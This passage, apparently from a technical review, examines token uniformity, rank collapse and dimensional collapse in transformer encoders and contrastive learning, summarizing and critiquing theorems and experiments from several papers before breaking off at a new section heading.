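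They also prove results for networks with MLPs and with residual connections. With an MLP in each layer, the bound includes a factor for how much the MLP can magnify differences between vectors, and a larger factor weakens the guarantee of collapse. With residual connections, infinitely many settings of the weights keep the residual from shrinking at any depth. Their example sets the value matrices to zero, which switches attention off, so the result shows that a network can avoid collapse but gives little evidence about whether a useful one does.

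Residual connections let information bypass any number of layers, so the output is a sum over many routes of different lengths. Dong and colleagues trained small models on three toy tasks and tested the routes separately. Routes through a single attention layer reached accuracies above 0.8 for memorizing labels, 0.6 for sorting letters and 0.65 for finding the outermost points of a set. Long routes did little better than guessing. This fits the theorem, since a long route applies attention many times with no residual connection in between.

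### Residual connections and the sign of the value matrix

In the two-token example, the residual connection only delays uniformity. Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner (2024), in *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing*, show that this depends on the value matrix. They study the update

$$X_{\ell} = X_{\ell-1} + A\,X_{\ell-1}\,W$$

where $W$ combines the value matrix with the matrix that projects a head's output back into the main vectors. Both $A$ and $W$ stay the same in all layers. The analysis uses eigenvalues, the factors by which a matrix stretches the vectors whose direction it does not change. Each layer multiplies a pattern in the tokens by $1 + \lambda_A \lambda_W$, where $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_W$ are eigenvalues of the two matrices. As depth grows, the pattern with the largest factor drowns out the rest.

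The example's attention matrix has an eigenvalue of 1 for the common part of the tokens and 0.2 for their difference. If $W$ leaves vectors unchanged, each layer multiplies the common part by 2 and the difference by 1.2, as above, so the common part comes to dominate. If $W$ multiplies every vector by −0.5, the factors are 0.5 and 0.9. The difference then grows relative to the common part by a factor of 1.8 per layer, and the two tokens end up pointing in opposite directions.

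Dovonon and colleagues prove the general version. When all eigenvalues of $W$ are positive, the tokens converge to the same direction. When they all lie between −1 and 0, the tokens generally stay distinct, so oversmoothing is not inevitable. The encoding is still poor in that case, because the tokens end up on a single line through the origin and their matrix approaches rank one. Keeping a higher rank requires several patterns to grow at exactly the same rate. Without the residual connection, the tokens always become uniform.

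The proof leaves out layer normalization and MLPs, which make the eigenvalues intractable. It also assumes that every attention weight is positive, which rules out decoders such as GPT-2, where a token cannot attend to later ones. It treats the eigenvalues of $A$ as real, although an attention matrix can have complex ones.

### Masks and layer normalization

A mask restricts which tokens can attend to which. Decoders use a causal mask, which hides all later tokens, and some models for long texts use a sliding window that hides everything except a token's neighbours. Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers*, prove that masks do not prevent uniformity in pure attention. It is enough that one token can reach all the others, directly or through intermediate tokens. Under a causal mask, the first token does. If every permitted weight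 is at least $\epsilon$ and the longest path from the central token has $r$ steps, the distance of the tokens from their mean after $t$ layers is at most

$$C\,(1-\epsilon^r)^{t/r}$$

for some constant $C$, provided that the weight matrices stay bounded.

Wu and colleagues conclude that local attention slows the collapse because its paths are longer. The formula alone doesn't prove this, since an upper bound only limits how slowly the tokens can converge. The bound can also be very loose. Completely uniform attention over 128 tokens makes them identical in a single layer, while the bound guarantees a reduction of less than 1% per layer. Their experiment with pure-attention versions of BERT supports the conclusion better, because the tokens converged under all four masks they tried, but more slowly under the local ones.

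Layer normalization rescales each token's vector to a standard length. Dong and colleagues argued that it plays no role in token uniformity because the weight matrices can absorb the rescaling. But the matrices can do so only if the rescaling is the same for all tokens, and layer normalization gives each token its own factor.

Wu and colleagues prove that the effect depends on the value matrix. If it only rotates or reflects vectors, tokens still converge to a single point under fairly general conditions. Other matrices can prevent this, as their example with two tokens and a causal mask shows. The first token attends only to itself, and the second gives equal weight to both. The value matrix turns $(a, b)$ into $(a, wa + b)$. Take $w = 2$ and let the first token sit at (0, 1), where it stays. Each layer then moves the second token from $(a, b)$ to

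$$\left(\tfrac{a}{2},\ \tfrac{2a + b + 1}{2}\right)$$

Without normalization, $a$ halves in every layer and the second token also converges to (0, 1). With normalization, (−0.5, −0.866) is a fixed point, because the layer halves this vector without turning it and the normalization restores its length. A token that starts at (−0.6, −0.8) comes within 0.003 of this point in two layers. The cosine between the two tokens then stays at −0.87.

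The example generalizes to longer texts and more dimensions. With causal attention, some choice of weights gives equilibria of every possible rank, and for a substantial set of starting texts the token representations never collapse to rank one. This refutes the claim that normalization has no effect. It doesn't show that training finds such weights, and the networks in these theorems have no residual connections or MLPs.

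Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention*, model depth as continuous time and include both the residual connection and normalization. They partly prove a 2024 conjecture that the tokens of a causal network gather at two opposite points on the sphere, along the eigenvector of the value matrix with the largest eigenvalue. The proof requires that eigenvalue to be positive, the value matrix to be symmetric, and the matrix that computes the attention scores to have a special block structure. Nguyen and colleagues write that trained transformers are unlikely to meet these conditions exactly.

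Their simulations show the two clusters with 200 layers in up to 128 dimensions, and with 64 tokens passing through 5,000 identical layers in two dimensions. These networks are far deeper than any language encoder, but the result still matters for measurement. If 64 tokens split evenly between two opposite points, their average pairwise cosine is −0.016, so TokSim would indicate no token uniformity even though the tokens have only two distinct vectors.

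### Where the normalization sits

The original transformer and BERT use Post-Norm, which normalizes the vectors after adding the residual connection. Most recent language models use Pre-Norm, which normalizes only the copy of the vectors that goes into attention or the MLP. Deep Post-Norm networks are hard to train, and *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces this difficulty to token uniformity.

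They measure token similarity $t$ as the share of the tokens' total squared length that belongs to their average vector, so $t$ is 1 when all tokens are identical. At the start of training, attention weights are nearly uniform, and causal attention gives each token roughly the average of itself and everything before it. For long texts, their formula for the expected rise in similarity from one attention step simplifies to

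$$\Delta t \approx \frac{s\,t\,(1-t)}{1 + s\,t}$$

where $s$ is the amount that attention adds relative to the main stream. In a Post-Norm network with standard initial weights, $s$ is 1/9 in every layer. A similarity of 0.5 then rises by 0.026 in one step, while the MLP lowers it by at most 0.011. Over 48 layers, the formula would take a similarity of 0.01 to about 0.6 if the MLPs had no effect. In a Pre-Norm network the main stream grows with depth, so $s$ shrinks and similarity rises more slowly.

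The formula relies on approximations, including the assumption that all pairs of tokens are equally similar. It matched the sign and rough scale of the changes in an untrained 48-layer network, with visible deviations. Wang and colleagues found stronger evidence for the mechanism by subtracting the uniform average from the attention matrix, which removed most of the rise in similarity.

Training may not undo the damage because the gradient, the signal used to adjust each layer, can fade as it travels backwards from the output. Post-Norm divides the whole gradient by the size of the vectors it normalizes, so the gradient shrinks on its way to the early layers if those vectors grow. Pre-Norm doesn't change the part of the gradient that travels along the residual connection. Wang and colleagues prove that the gradient shrinks under Post-Norm when the tokens are already identical and the vectors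 have grown enough.

They then trained the 48-layer decoder, with about 180 million parameters, on web text. At a learning rate of 0.0006, it trained stably for 40,000 steps. At 0.0008, it collapsed around step 2,644, and within a few steps the gradients in the early layers fell by orders of magnitude. In the collapsed runs they checked, the loss stayed close to that of a model that ignores context and predicts every token by its overall frequency. Wang and colleagues do not know what triggers the collapse at a particular step. The stable run shows that a 48-layer Post-Norm model does not always collapse.

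Everett (2026), in *Transforming Rank*, reaches a similar explanation by studying networks without attention, which cannot develop token uniformity because their tokens never interact. Everett measures the effective rank of the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how the output responds to small changes in the input. The loss of rank depends on the size of each block's contribution relative to the residual connection. Post-Norm keeps this ratio constant, so every block destroys some rank and the total falls towards zero. Under Pre-Norm the ratio falls with the square root of depth and the rank levels off. The $s$ of Wang and colleagues behaves like the square of this ratio.

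Everett tested whether a network's initial rank predicts whether it can be trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten image classes. Pre-Norm networks kept an effective rank above 20% of their width and trained at every depth and initial scale tested. Where the effective rank of Post-Norm networks had fallen to 1–2% of their width, accuracy dropped towards the 10% expected from guessing. These are small image networks, so the result shows how architecture affects trainability in general, not in text encoders specifically.

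Another of Everett's results is relevant to anisotropy because it compares vectors from different inputs. Activation functions such as ReLU never output negative numbers, so each block adds an average vector that all inputs share. In random networks with 512 blocks, the strongest direction accounted for 70% of the squared length of the output vectors, which corresponds to an average cosine of roughly 0.7 between unrelated inputs. With tanh, whose outputs average zero, the share was 8%. Vectors can therefore occupy a narrow cone before any training, although 512 blocks is an extreme depth.

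### What happens in trained networks

Tokens in trained transformers become more similar in deeper layers, but they do not collapse completely as they do in the pure-attention theorems. Wu and colleagues ran 3,000 Wikipedia excerpts through pretrained BERT, GPT-2, T5 and ALBERT. The token matrices kept full rank in all four models, while the absolute cosines between tokens rose with depth.

Dovonon and colleagues found that similarity between tokens does not always rise with depth. It rose in vision transformers trained on ImageNet, fell in a small one trained on CIFAR-100, and went up and down in a BERT variant. No single component determines the direction. In the BERT variant, attention raised the average cosine similarity between tokens by 0.26 and MLPs raised it by 0.11, while layer normalization lowered it by 0.27.

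Dovonon and colleagues also tested their theorem by training networks whose eigenvalues could only be negative or only positive. In the CIFAR-100 model, attention lowered the cosine similarity by 0.086 with negative eigenvalues and raised it by 0.052 with positive ones, as the theorem predicts. In the BERT variant, attention raised it by 0.258 with negative eigenvalues and by only 0.035 with positive ones, the opposite of the predicted pattern. They suspect layer normalization, whose learned weights can reverse the effect when they are negative. For text, then, the sign of the eigenvalues alone is a poor predictor of whether attention makes tokens more alike.

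Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026), in *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*, study when spreading attention over more tokens makes them more alike. Their theorem covers a single attention step with a residual connection and normalization, and compares a token that attends only to itself with one that attends evenly to everything before it. The effect depends on how the value transformation acts on the token-specific part of each vector. If the transformation simply multiplies every vector by a number $h$, broader attention increases similarity when $h$ is positive and decreases it when $h$ lies between −1 and 0. Dovonon and colleagues found the same ranges for many layers.

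In four pretrained decoders (LLaMA3-8B, Gemma-7B, GPT2-XL and Mistral-7B), roughly half of the heads met the condition under which broader attention increases similarity, and few met the opposite condition. In LLaMA3-8B, the value transformation made tokens less similar, and the attention matrix then made them slightly more similar than they had been at the start. Replacing the learned attention weights with uniform ones raised the similarity much further. Under the theorems, a network can cancel the averaging through its value matrices, but these models mostly limit it by attending to few tokens.

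Many heads do this with an attention sink, where tokens put most of their attention on a marker at the beginning of the text. The marker's value vector is close to zero, so the head adds almost nothing. A head could also let each token attend only to itself. This diagonal pattern is rarer, and dominated 6% of the heads in GPT-2 medium, 0.6% in Llama 3.1-8B and 9.5% in Gemma 7B. Súkeník and colleagues attribute the difference to the penalty that training puts on large weights. In a simplified case with 100 tokens, the penalty for the diagonal pattern is ten times as large as for a sink. All of these models are decoders, so the figures may not carry over to encoders such as BERT, whose tokens attend in both directions.

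### When smoothing helps

Zhang and Papyan (2026), in *Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations*, found that transformers can work better when they have a direct way to smooth their tokens, whereas the research so far treats token uniformity as a defect. Their method replaces the attention matrix $A$ in some heads with $I - A$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. A Laplacian head therefore outputs the difference between each token and the weighted mean that an ordinary head would output.

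In the two-token example, $I - A$ has an eigenvalue of 0 for the common part and 0.8 for the difference. The layer therefore leaves the common part unchanged, and it multiplies the difference by 0.6 if the value matrix multiplies vectors by −0.5, or by 1.4 if the value matrix multiplies them by +0.5. The network can thus learn to make tokens more or less alike without changing their average.

Zhang and Papyan trained each model with and without Laplacian heads, using the same procedure. The gains appeared in images and in text:

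| Task | Measure | Standard heads | With Laplacian heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classification | Accuracy | 81.45% | 82.73% (3 of 12 heads) |
| CIFAR-100 classification | Accuracy | 75.12% | 77.04% (all 12 heads) |
| Language model, 135 million parameters | Bits per byte | 0.8775 | 0.8741 (all heads) |
| Language model, 477 million parameters | Bits per byte | 0.7624 | 0.7570 (all heads) |
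| Language model, 1.45 billion parameters | Bits per byte | 0.6850 | 0.6790 (all heads) |

Bits per byte measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. The language models improve consistently, but by less than 1%.

The networks with Laplacian heads also had smoother tokens. In the image classifiers, the tokens of one image varied less, and the variance between classes made up a larger share of the total. In the language models, the tokens of a text varied along fewer directions. The experiments do not show that smoothing caused the gains, because the new heads also change what the network can compute.

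The benefit of smoothing probably depends on the task. All the tokens of an image share one label, so a classifier loses little by making them alike. Each token in a language model has to predict a different next word, and Zhang and Papyan do not expect these tokens to collapse completely. An encoder that produces a single vector per text is closer to the image classifier. That could help explain why the contrastively trained encoders of Xiao and colleagues combine very similar tokens with good sentence vectors, but Zhang and Papyan did not test text encoders. Their results are still evidence against assuming that every method should push tokens apart, as ContraNorm does.

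## Proofs about the contrastive loss: why it spreads vectors and how dimensions still collapse

The proofs about attention concern the tokens of a single text, whereas the contrastive loss compares pooled vectors, one per text. Some proofs about this loss show that the vectors that minimize it fill the whole sphere. Others follow a network's weights during training and show that some dimensions can stay almost empty. These results are compatible because training does not have to reach the minimum.

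### The loss as two terms

InfoNCE is the negative logarithm of a fraction, so it splits into two parts. The numerator contributes $-\cos/\tau$ for a text and its positive, which falls as the two move together. The denominator contributes the logarithm of a sum over all candidates, which falls as the negatives move away. Wang and Isola prove what becomes of the two parts as the number of negatives $M$ grows without limit. For vectors $f(x)$ of length 1,

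$$\mathcal{L} - \log M \;\to\; -\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)\cdot f(x^+)\big] \;+\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{x^-}\, e^{f(x)\cdot f(x^-)/\tau}\Big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average, $x^+$ is the positive of $x$, and $x^-$ is a random text from the same data. The first term measures alignment and is smallest exactly when every text has the same vector as its positive. The second term measures uniformity on the sphere. If an encoder exists that spreads the vectors perfectly evenly, only such an encoder minimizes this term.

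Because the second term is exponential, at a temperature of 0.05 a negative with a cosine of 0.5 adds about 22,000 times as much to the sum as one at right angles, so vectors on the far side of the sphere cannot make up for a few close neighbours. They could if the loss simply averaged the cosines. Wang and Isola point out that any set of vectors with a mean of zero minimizes the average dot product, including the compass set and even two tight clusters at opposite points.

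They also show that, on a finite dataset, the second term equals, up to a constant, the negative of an estimate of the vectors' entropy, which is high when the vectors are hard to predict. Many researchers had explained InfoNCE as maximizing the mutual information between a text and its positive. Wang and Isola consider that explanation inconsistent with practice, because optimizing a tighter bound on mutual information can produce worse encoders.

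### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem describes a limit as the number of negatives, $M$, grows, and its bound on the distance from that limit shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{M}$. Some image methods use 65,536 negatives. A sentence encoder with a batch of 64 has 63, so its bound is about 32 times larger.

A perfectly even spread may also be impossible. If the data vary in fewer dimensions than the sphere has, no smooth encoder can map them onto the whole sphere. With a finite dataset and random augmentations, no encoder can be both perfectly aligned and perfectly uniform. Perfect alignment gives all versions of an item the same vector, which leaves only a finite number of points on the sphere. The theorem gives the minimum of each term separately and provides little information about the compromise between them.

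That compromise can leave some dimensions unused. For an even spread over $d$ dimensions, the second term is about $1/(2d\tau^2)$, or $200/d$ at a temperature of 0.05. The term is 0.26 when all 768 dimensions of BERT-base are in use and 0.52 when half are. An encoder could offset the increase by raising the average cosine between positives by only 0.013. The uniformity term is smallest when every dimension is in use, but leaving several hundred unused raises it only slightly. Fang and colleagues found the same insensitivity in Wang and Isola's metric, which is even less sensitive because it corresponds to a temperature of 0.25.

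Finally, the theorem compares all possible encoders and does not describe how a particular network learns, so gradient descent could still settle on vectors that leave some dimensions empty.

### SimCSE's argument about the spectrum

Gao and colleagues used the second term to argue that contrastive learning reduces anisotropy. Take $m$ sentences, give each vector length 1, and put the vectors in the rows of a matrix $W$. Then $WW^\top$ contains the cosine of every pair of sentences, with ones on the diagonal. The argument has four steps:

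1. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality). The second term is therefore at least the mean entry of $WW^\top$ divided by $\tau$, and pushing the term down forces down a ceiling on the mean cosine.
2. The eigenvalues of $WW^\top$ are the squares of the singular values of $W$. They always add up to $m$, because that is the sum of the diagonal.
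3. If all entries of $WW^\top$ are positive, their sum is an upper bound on the largest eigenvalue.
4. Lowering the sum should therefore lower the largest eigenvalue. Since the total stays the same, the other eigenvalues have to grow, which makes the spectrum flatter.

The conclusion is easy to check in a simple case. If 64 sentences all have a cosine of 0.75 with each other, the largest eigenvalue of their cosine similarity matrix is 48.25 and the other 63 are 0.25 each. If training lowers the cosine to 0.1, the largest eigenvalue falls to 7.3 and the others rise to 0.9.

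The third step is too weak to prove this in general. When no entry is negative, the sum of the entries is at least $m$, because the diagonal alone adds up to $m$. But the largest eigenvalue can never exceed $m$, because the eigenvalues also add up to $m$. The bound therefore holds for any set of vectors, and lowering the sum never makes it informative.

A different inequality repairs the argument. If all cosines lie between 0 and 1 and the entries of $WW^\top$ add up to $S$, the largest eigenvalue is at most $1 + \sqrt{S - m}$. This holds because the off-diagonal part of the matrix cannot stretch any vector by more than the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and squaring a cosine between 0 and 1 never makes it larger. For the 64 sentences with a cosine of 0.1, the limit is about 21, compared with the trivial limit of 64. So Gao and colleagues are right that lower positive cosines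 mean a smaller top eigenvalue, but not for the reason they give.

The condition that all cosines are positive remains a problem. Gao and colleagues report that it usually holds for their sentence pairs, but successful training brings the average cosine close to zero, where many cosines are negative. Two equal clusters at opposite points have a mean cosine of zero and a largest eigenvalue of $m$, the largest possible value. The exponential in the original loss heavily penalizes such clusters, but Jensen's inequality replaces it with a plain average that does not penalize them.

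The argument concerns uncentred vectors, whose largest eigenvalue mostly reflects how far their mean is from the origin. It therefore explains why contrastive training widens the narrow cone, but it does not show whether the vectors use all their dimensions.

The measurements are consistent with the conclusion about the cone. Gao and colleagues found that, on sentences from an STS benchmark, the singular values of plain BERT vectors fell off fastest. The spectrum was flatter after contrastive training and flatter still after whitening, which transforms the vectors after training to equalize their spectrum.

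### Collapse when augmentation noise is strong

Jing and colleagues study how the weights change during training. Their simplest model has one weight matrix $W$, which turns an input $x$ into a vector $z = Wx$. The positive is the same input with random noise added, which stands in for augmentation, the random cropping and recolouring that image methods use to make two versions of a picture. The loss is a version of InfoNCE that compares squared distances instead of cosines. If gradient descent takes infinitely small steps, the weights follow

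$$\frac{dW}{dt} = WX, \qquad X = C_{\text{data}} - C_{\text{aug}}$$

$C_{\text{data}}$ is a weighted covariance matrix of the differences between different inputs, and $C_{\text{aug}}$ is the same for the differences between an input and its augmented copy. A pair of different inputs gets more weight if the network still maps them to similar vectors, and an augmented copy gets more weight if the network does not yet match it to its input.

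For a fixed $X$, the solution is $W(t) = W(0)\,e^{Xt}$. Each eigenvector of $X$ is a direction in the input, and the weights in that direction change by a factor of $e^{\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue. Suppose the data have a variance of 1 in one of these directions. If the noise has a variance of 0.5 there, $\lambda$ is 0.5, and the weights grow by a factor of 148 by time 10. If the noise has a variance of 1.5, $\lambda$ is −0.5, and the weights shrink to 0.7% of their starting value, so the direction nearly disappears from the output.

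When two versions of the same picture differ more along a direction than two different pictures do, the network reaches a lower loss by ignoring that direction than by using it to tell pictures apart.

Jing and colleagues tested the result with a 16×16 weight matrix. The inputs varied equally in all 16 directions, and the noise affected only eight of them. As they increased the noise, singular values of the weight matrix vanished.

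The proof treats $X$ as constant, although the weights in $X$ depend on the current similarities and therefore on $W$. Jing and colleagues also note that the proof applies only to linear networks. A nonlinear network may be able to remove noise that a single matrix cannot, so how much augmentation counts as strong would depend on the network's capacity.

### Collapse when layers interact

Dimensions can also collapse when the noise is weak. Jing and colleagues show this for a network with two weight matrices, $z = W_2W_1x$, when $X$ has only positive eigenvalues. A single matrix would keep all its directions in this case.

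Any matrix can be written as a rotation, a stretch along separate axes and another rotation, and the singular values are the stretch factors. Jing and colleagues prove that training aligns the two matrices, so that the strongest output direction of $W_1$ becomes the strongest input direction of $W_2$, and so on down the list. The proof requires that the singular values within each matrix end up different from one another. After alignment, each pair of matching singular values follows

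$$\frac{d\sigma_1}{dt} = \sigma_1\sigma_2^2\,s, \qquad \frac{d\sigma_2}{dt} = \sigma_2\sigma_1^2\,s$$

where $s$ is the strength of $X$ in the corresponding direction. If the two start out equal, they stay equal, and each one grows at a rate of $s\sigma^3$. A singular value that is five times smaller therefore grows 125 times more slowly.

With $s$ fixed at 1, the equation has the solution $\sigma(t) = \sigma(0)/\sqrt{1 - 2\sigma(0)^2t}$. The table compares this solution at time 1.9 with that of a single layer, where $\sigma$ grows at a rate proportional to $\sigma$, for two starting values.

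| Starting value | One layer, time 1.9 | Two layers, time 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.34 | 2.24 |
| 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.102 |

In the single layer, the larger value stays exactly five times the smaller one. In the two-layer network, it grows to 22 times the smaller one, because the smaller one hardly changes. The gap in output variance is much larger, because the variance in each direction depends on the fourth power of $\sigma$. The strong direction starts with 625 times the variance of the weak one and ends with about 230,000 times as much, which leaves the weak direction with almost none of the total variance.

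No singular value shrinks in this model, and with $s$ fixed, the smaller one would also start growing rapidly around time 50. Jing and colleagues' equations therefore show only that weak directions fall far behind, not that the covariance matrix of the output "becomes low-rank", as they conclude. The weak directions stay behind if training stops or the loss levels off before they catch up. This is likely in practice, because $X$ weakens once the network can tell the inputs apart.

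In simulations by Jing and colleagues, two 16×16 matrices aligned as the theorem predicts, and the smallest singular values stayed far below the others. The starting matrices were chosen to have clearly different singular values. Jing and colleagues expect randomly initialized networks to align only in blocks, because some of their singular values are nearly equal.

Depth makes the collapse worse. With $L$ aligned layers, the same derivation gives a growth rate proportional to $\sigma^{2L-1}$, so three layers would replace the cube with a fifth power. In the simulations, a single layer had no collapsed dimensions, and adding layers also increased their number. Putting ReLU activations between the layers made little difference.

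### Image networks and the projector

Jing and colleagues had observed collapse in an image encoder trained with SimCLR, a standard contrastive method, for 100 epochs on ImageNet. In the Meta AI blog post *Understanding and mitigating dimensional collapse in contrastive learning methods* (2022), Jing and Tian reported that about 30 singular values had dropped to zero, so almost a quarter of the 128 output dimensions were unused.

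The 128-number vectors are not what a user of the encoder would see. SimCLR places a small extra network, the projector, between the encoder and the loss. Users discard it after training and keep the encoder's own vector, which has 2,048 numbers. When Jing and colleagues trained SimCLR without a projector, the encoder's vector collapsed instead. They then fitted a linear classifier to the vectors of each frozen encoder and measured its accuracy on ImageNet:

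| Training setup | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nonlinear projector with two layers | 66.5% |
| Linear projector | 61.1% |
| No projector | 51.5% |
| DirectCLR | 62.7% |

They test the theory with their own method, DirectCLR. If neighbouring layers align by themselves, the rotations in a linear projector are redundant, because the encoder's last layer will adapt to any rotation. If training makes the projector low-rank anyway, it can be fixed as low-rank from the start. DirectCLR therefore has no projector and applies the loss only to the first part of the encoder's vector.

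The coordinates left out of the loss still carry useful information. The gradient passes back through the last block of the network, which mixes it across all the channels of an earlier layer, and a residual connection carries that layer's output forward to the whole vector. A classifier that used only the coordinates in the loss reached 47.9% accuracy, against 62.7% for the full vector. Choosing a different random subset of coordinates at every step gave 43.0%, which fits the theory, since layers cannot align to a target that keeps changing.

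Other variants also behaved as the theory predicts. A projector restricted to rotations reached 52.2%, about the same as no projector, while a trainable diagonal projector reached 60.2%, about the same as a full linear one. But the nonlinear projector scored almost four points higher than DirectCLR, and Jing and colleagues say that their theory does not fully explain why a nonlinear projector prevents collapse. They add that DirectCLR relies on the encoder's last block, which acts as a kind of nonlinear projector.

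Manna, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of the Projector in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, trained image networks with and without a projector on three datasets and compared the spectra of the last two encoder layers. Without a projector, the last layer collapsed clearly, while the spectrum of the layer before it barely changed. With a projector, the very small singular values appeared in the projector's last layer. The collapse thus occurs mainly in the layer whose output goes into the loss, so placing a projector between the encoder and the loss protects the encoder.

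Manna and colleagues criticize Jing and colleagues' account of the causes of collapse for relying on toy examples, but their own proofs also use linear layers. One shows that if the input to a layer varies in every direction, an output direction can be completely empty only if the weights leading to it are zero. This nearly restates the problem, because it does not explain why training produces such weights. Another shows that an almost empty direction can also arise in other ways, for example when the last layer reads mostly from directions that the previous layer hardly uses. Jing and colleagues' equations are still the better explanation of how training produces the weights, and Manna and colleagues' measurements show where in a real network to expect the effect.

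### Collapse from large training steps

Li, Nguyen and Pimentel-Alarcón (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Orthonormal Prototypes*, attribute dimensional collapse to the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Jing and colleagues' equations assume infinitely small steps, so they cannot describe this cause.

Li and colleagues first prove that InfoNCE has a zero gradient when all vectors are identical or lie on a single line through the origin, so its gradient cannot move an encoder out of either state. Cosine similarity ignores length, so the loss changes only when a vector's direction changes. When all vectors lie on one line, the loss pushes and pulls them only along that line, which doesn't change their direction.

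They describe the collapsed state as a local optimum, but the proof establishes only a zero gradient. Two texts with the same vector have a loss of 0.69. At a temperature of 0.1, turning the two vectors 30 degrees apart while keeping each one aligned with its positive lowers the loss to 0.23. A small disturbance should therefore be enough to move the vectors out of the collapsed state, so something other than this loss has to drive them into it.

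Li and colleagues think this happens because the repulsion overshoots. If all vectors lean towards one side, the loss pushes each of them back. Small steps remove the lean gradually, but a large step carries all the vectors past the centre together, so they lean to the other side. In a simulation, they placed 50 random points in 50 dimensions, each with its positive at the same place, and applied gradient descent directly to the points at a temperature of 0.1. The points spread out at learning rates of 0.01 and 0.1, but at a rate of 1 their average shifted sharply and they collapsed onto a line.

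Li and colleagues also derive a safe range for the learning rate $\eta$, centred on $\tau/2$, from a bound on the average vector after one step:

$$\lVert\mu_1\rVert \le \left|\Big(1 - \frac{2\eta}{\tau}\Big)\frac{2}{\sigma^2}\,\frac{n}{1+n}\right| \lVert\mu_0\rVert$$

where $n$ is the number of negatives and $\sigma$ is the length of the shortest vector. The bound cannot be right. At a learning rate of zero, nothing moves and the average must stay the same, but if the shortest vector has length 2, the formula puts the new average at no more than half the old one. The mistake is in the algebra. The derivation has an expression of the form $1 - (2\eta/\tau)b$ and replaces it with $(1 - 2\eta/\tau)b$, which is only correct when $b$ is 1. The safe range and the supposed optimum of $\tau/2$ therefore have no proof behind them.

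The simulation result does not depend on the formula, and experiments with real networks are consistent with it. When Li and colleagues trained image classifiers at learning rates from 0.1 to 10, the standard contrastive losses failed at 10 on both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They interpret this as complete collapse, but accuracy alone cannot distinguish collapse from other kinds of training instability. Complete collapse is also more extreme than the failure in SimCLR, where about 100 of the 128 dimensions remained in use at an ordinary learning rate.

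### Do the proofs apply to sentence encoders?

Jing and colleagues' proofs cover linear networks that start from simple weights and learn from noisy copies of their inputs. Most sentence encoders instead start from a pretrained transformer, and the only noise in Gao and colleagues' unsupervised method is dropout. These differences affect separate parts of the argument.

Strong augmentation is unlikely to cause collapse when the augmentation is dropout. Without dropout, both copies of a sentence get the same vector, so $C_{\text{aug}}$ is zero and $X$ has no negative eigenvalues. Yet Gao and colleagues found that removing dropout lowered the STS correlation from 82.5 to 71.1, which suggests that noise is not the main danger. They call the result a representation collapse, but their plot shows the vectors spreading out over the sphere in this run as in the others. Alignment, which they measured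 on pairs of sentences that people had rated as similar, got worse. Identical copies satisfy the alignment term automatically, so the loss does not push the encoder to keep paraphrases together.

A later experiment also suggests that these encoders have too little noise more often than too much. In *SimCSE++*, Xu, Shao and colleagues (2023) reduced the noise in the positives by averaging ten passes through the encoder, and the average STS correlation fell from 76.25 to 65.55. When they added noise, it fell only to 75.25. Heavier text augmentations, such as deleting words, could still trigger the collapse that Jing and colleagues describe. But they also change the meaning of the text, which would hurt performance even without collapse.

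Small batches create a problem that Jing and colleagues' image experiments did not have. $C_{\text{data}}$ is built from differences between the inputs in a batch, and $N$ inputs differ in at most $N-1$ independent directions. Jing and colleagues trained with batches of 4,096 images and vectors of 2,048 numbers. With 64 sentences and 768 dimensions, $X$ has at most 63 positive eigenvalues at each step, so at least 705 directions are not pushed outwards. Xu and colleagues found the same limit in the correlation matrix of a 64-sentence batch, which had a rank of only 64. Different batches cover different directions, so the average over many steps can still be positive everywhere, but the two-layer proof assumes that $X$ is positive in all directions at all times, which is false at every step.

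Pretraining matters for the collapse caused by interacting layers, because the equations amplify initial differences. A pretrained encoder begins with some directions much stronger than others. Under the equations, these would grow first, which could preserve or worsen an uneven spectrum. However, the uniformity term pushes hardest on vectors that are close together, and a pretrained encoder has many of those. Fine-tuning is also brief, about 15,600 steps for a million sentences in batches of 64, which gives weak directions less time to fall behind. The proofs do not establish which effect is strongest, because no linear model includes all of them.

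Training without a projector is an indirect test of how much collapse in the last layer matters. Gao and colleagues add a projector, an extra layer on top of the CLS vector, and for unsupervised training they get the best results by removing it afterwards, as image researchers do. Training without it lowers their score by only 1.6 points out of 100, from 82.5 to 80.9, and in supervised training it makes almost no difference. Jing and colleagues lost 15 points of ImageNet accuracy without a projector. The two scores measure different things, but the drops differ enough to suggest that collapse in the last layer is a smaller problem for encoders that start out pretrained.

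Wang and Isola's theorem carries over more easily because it makes no assumption about the network. Its main condition, a very large number of negatives, seems to matter less for pretrained encoders. Gao and colleagues found that batch sizes from 64 to 512 worked about equally well if they adjusted the learning rate, and they attribute this to the pretrained weights being a good starting point.

Wang and Isola also tested their alignment and uniformity terms on text, using 108 recurrent sentence encoders trained on neighbouring sentences from books. Encoders that did well on both terms also tended to classify reviews accurately. But training directly on the two terms instead of InfoNCE lowered accuracy from 77.5% to 73.8% on film reviews and from 83.9% to 81.0% on product reviews. The same substitution had raised accuracy on a 100-class subset of ImageNet from 72.8% to 74.6%. InfoNCE may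 therefore help text encoders in a way that alignment and uniformity do not capture, at least with their batch size of 400 sentences.

None of these proofs covers token uniformity. The loss is computed from one pooled vector per text, so under mean pooling a text with identical tokens has the same loss as one with widely scattered tokens and the same average. The steep rise in similarity between tokens in the same sentence that Xiao and colleagues measured after contrastive training must therefore come from how the transformer produces its pooled vectors, which the linear models leave out.

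## Measurements of pretrained encoders: narrow cones and outlier dimensions

Contrastive training usually starts from a pretrained model, so an encoder inherits any faults in that model. Most measurements of these faults concern BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, which date from 2018 and 2019. In nearly every layer of these models, the vectors of unrelated words crowd into a narrow cone. One to three coordinates often account for most of the crowding, and researchers still disagree about where those coordinates come from.

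### Random words, layer by layer

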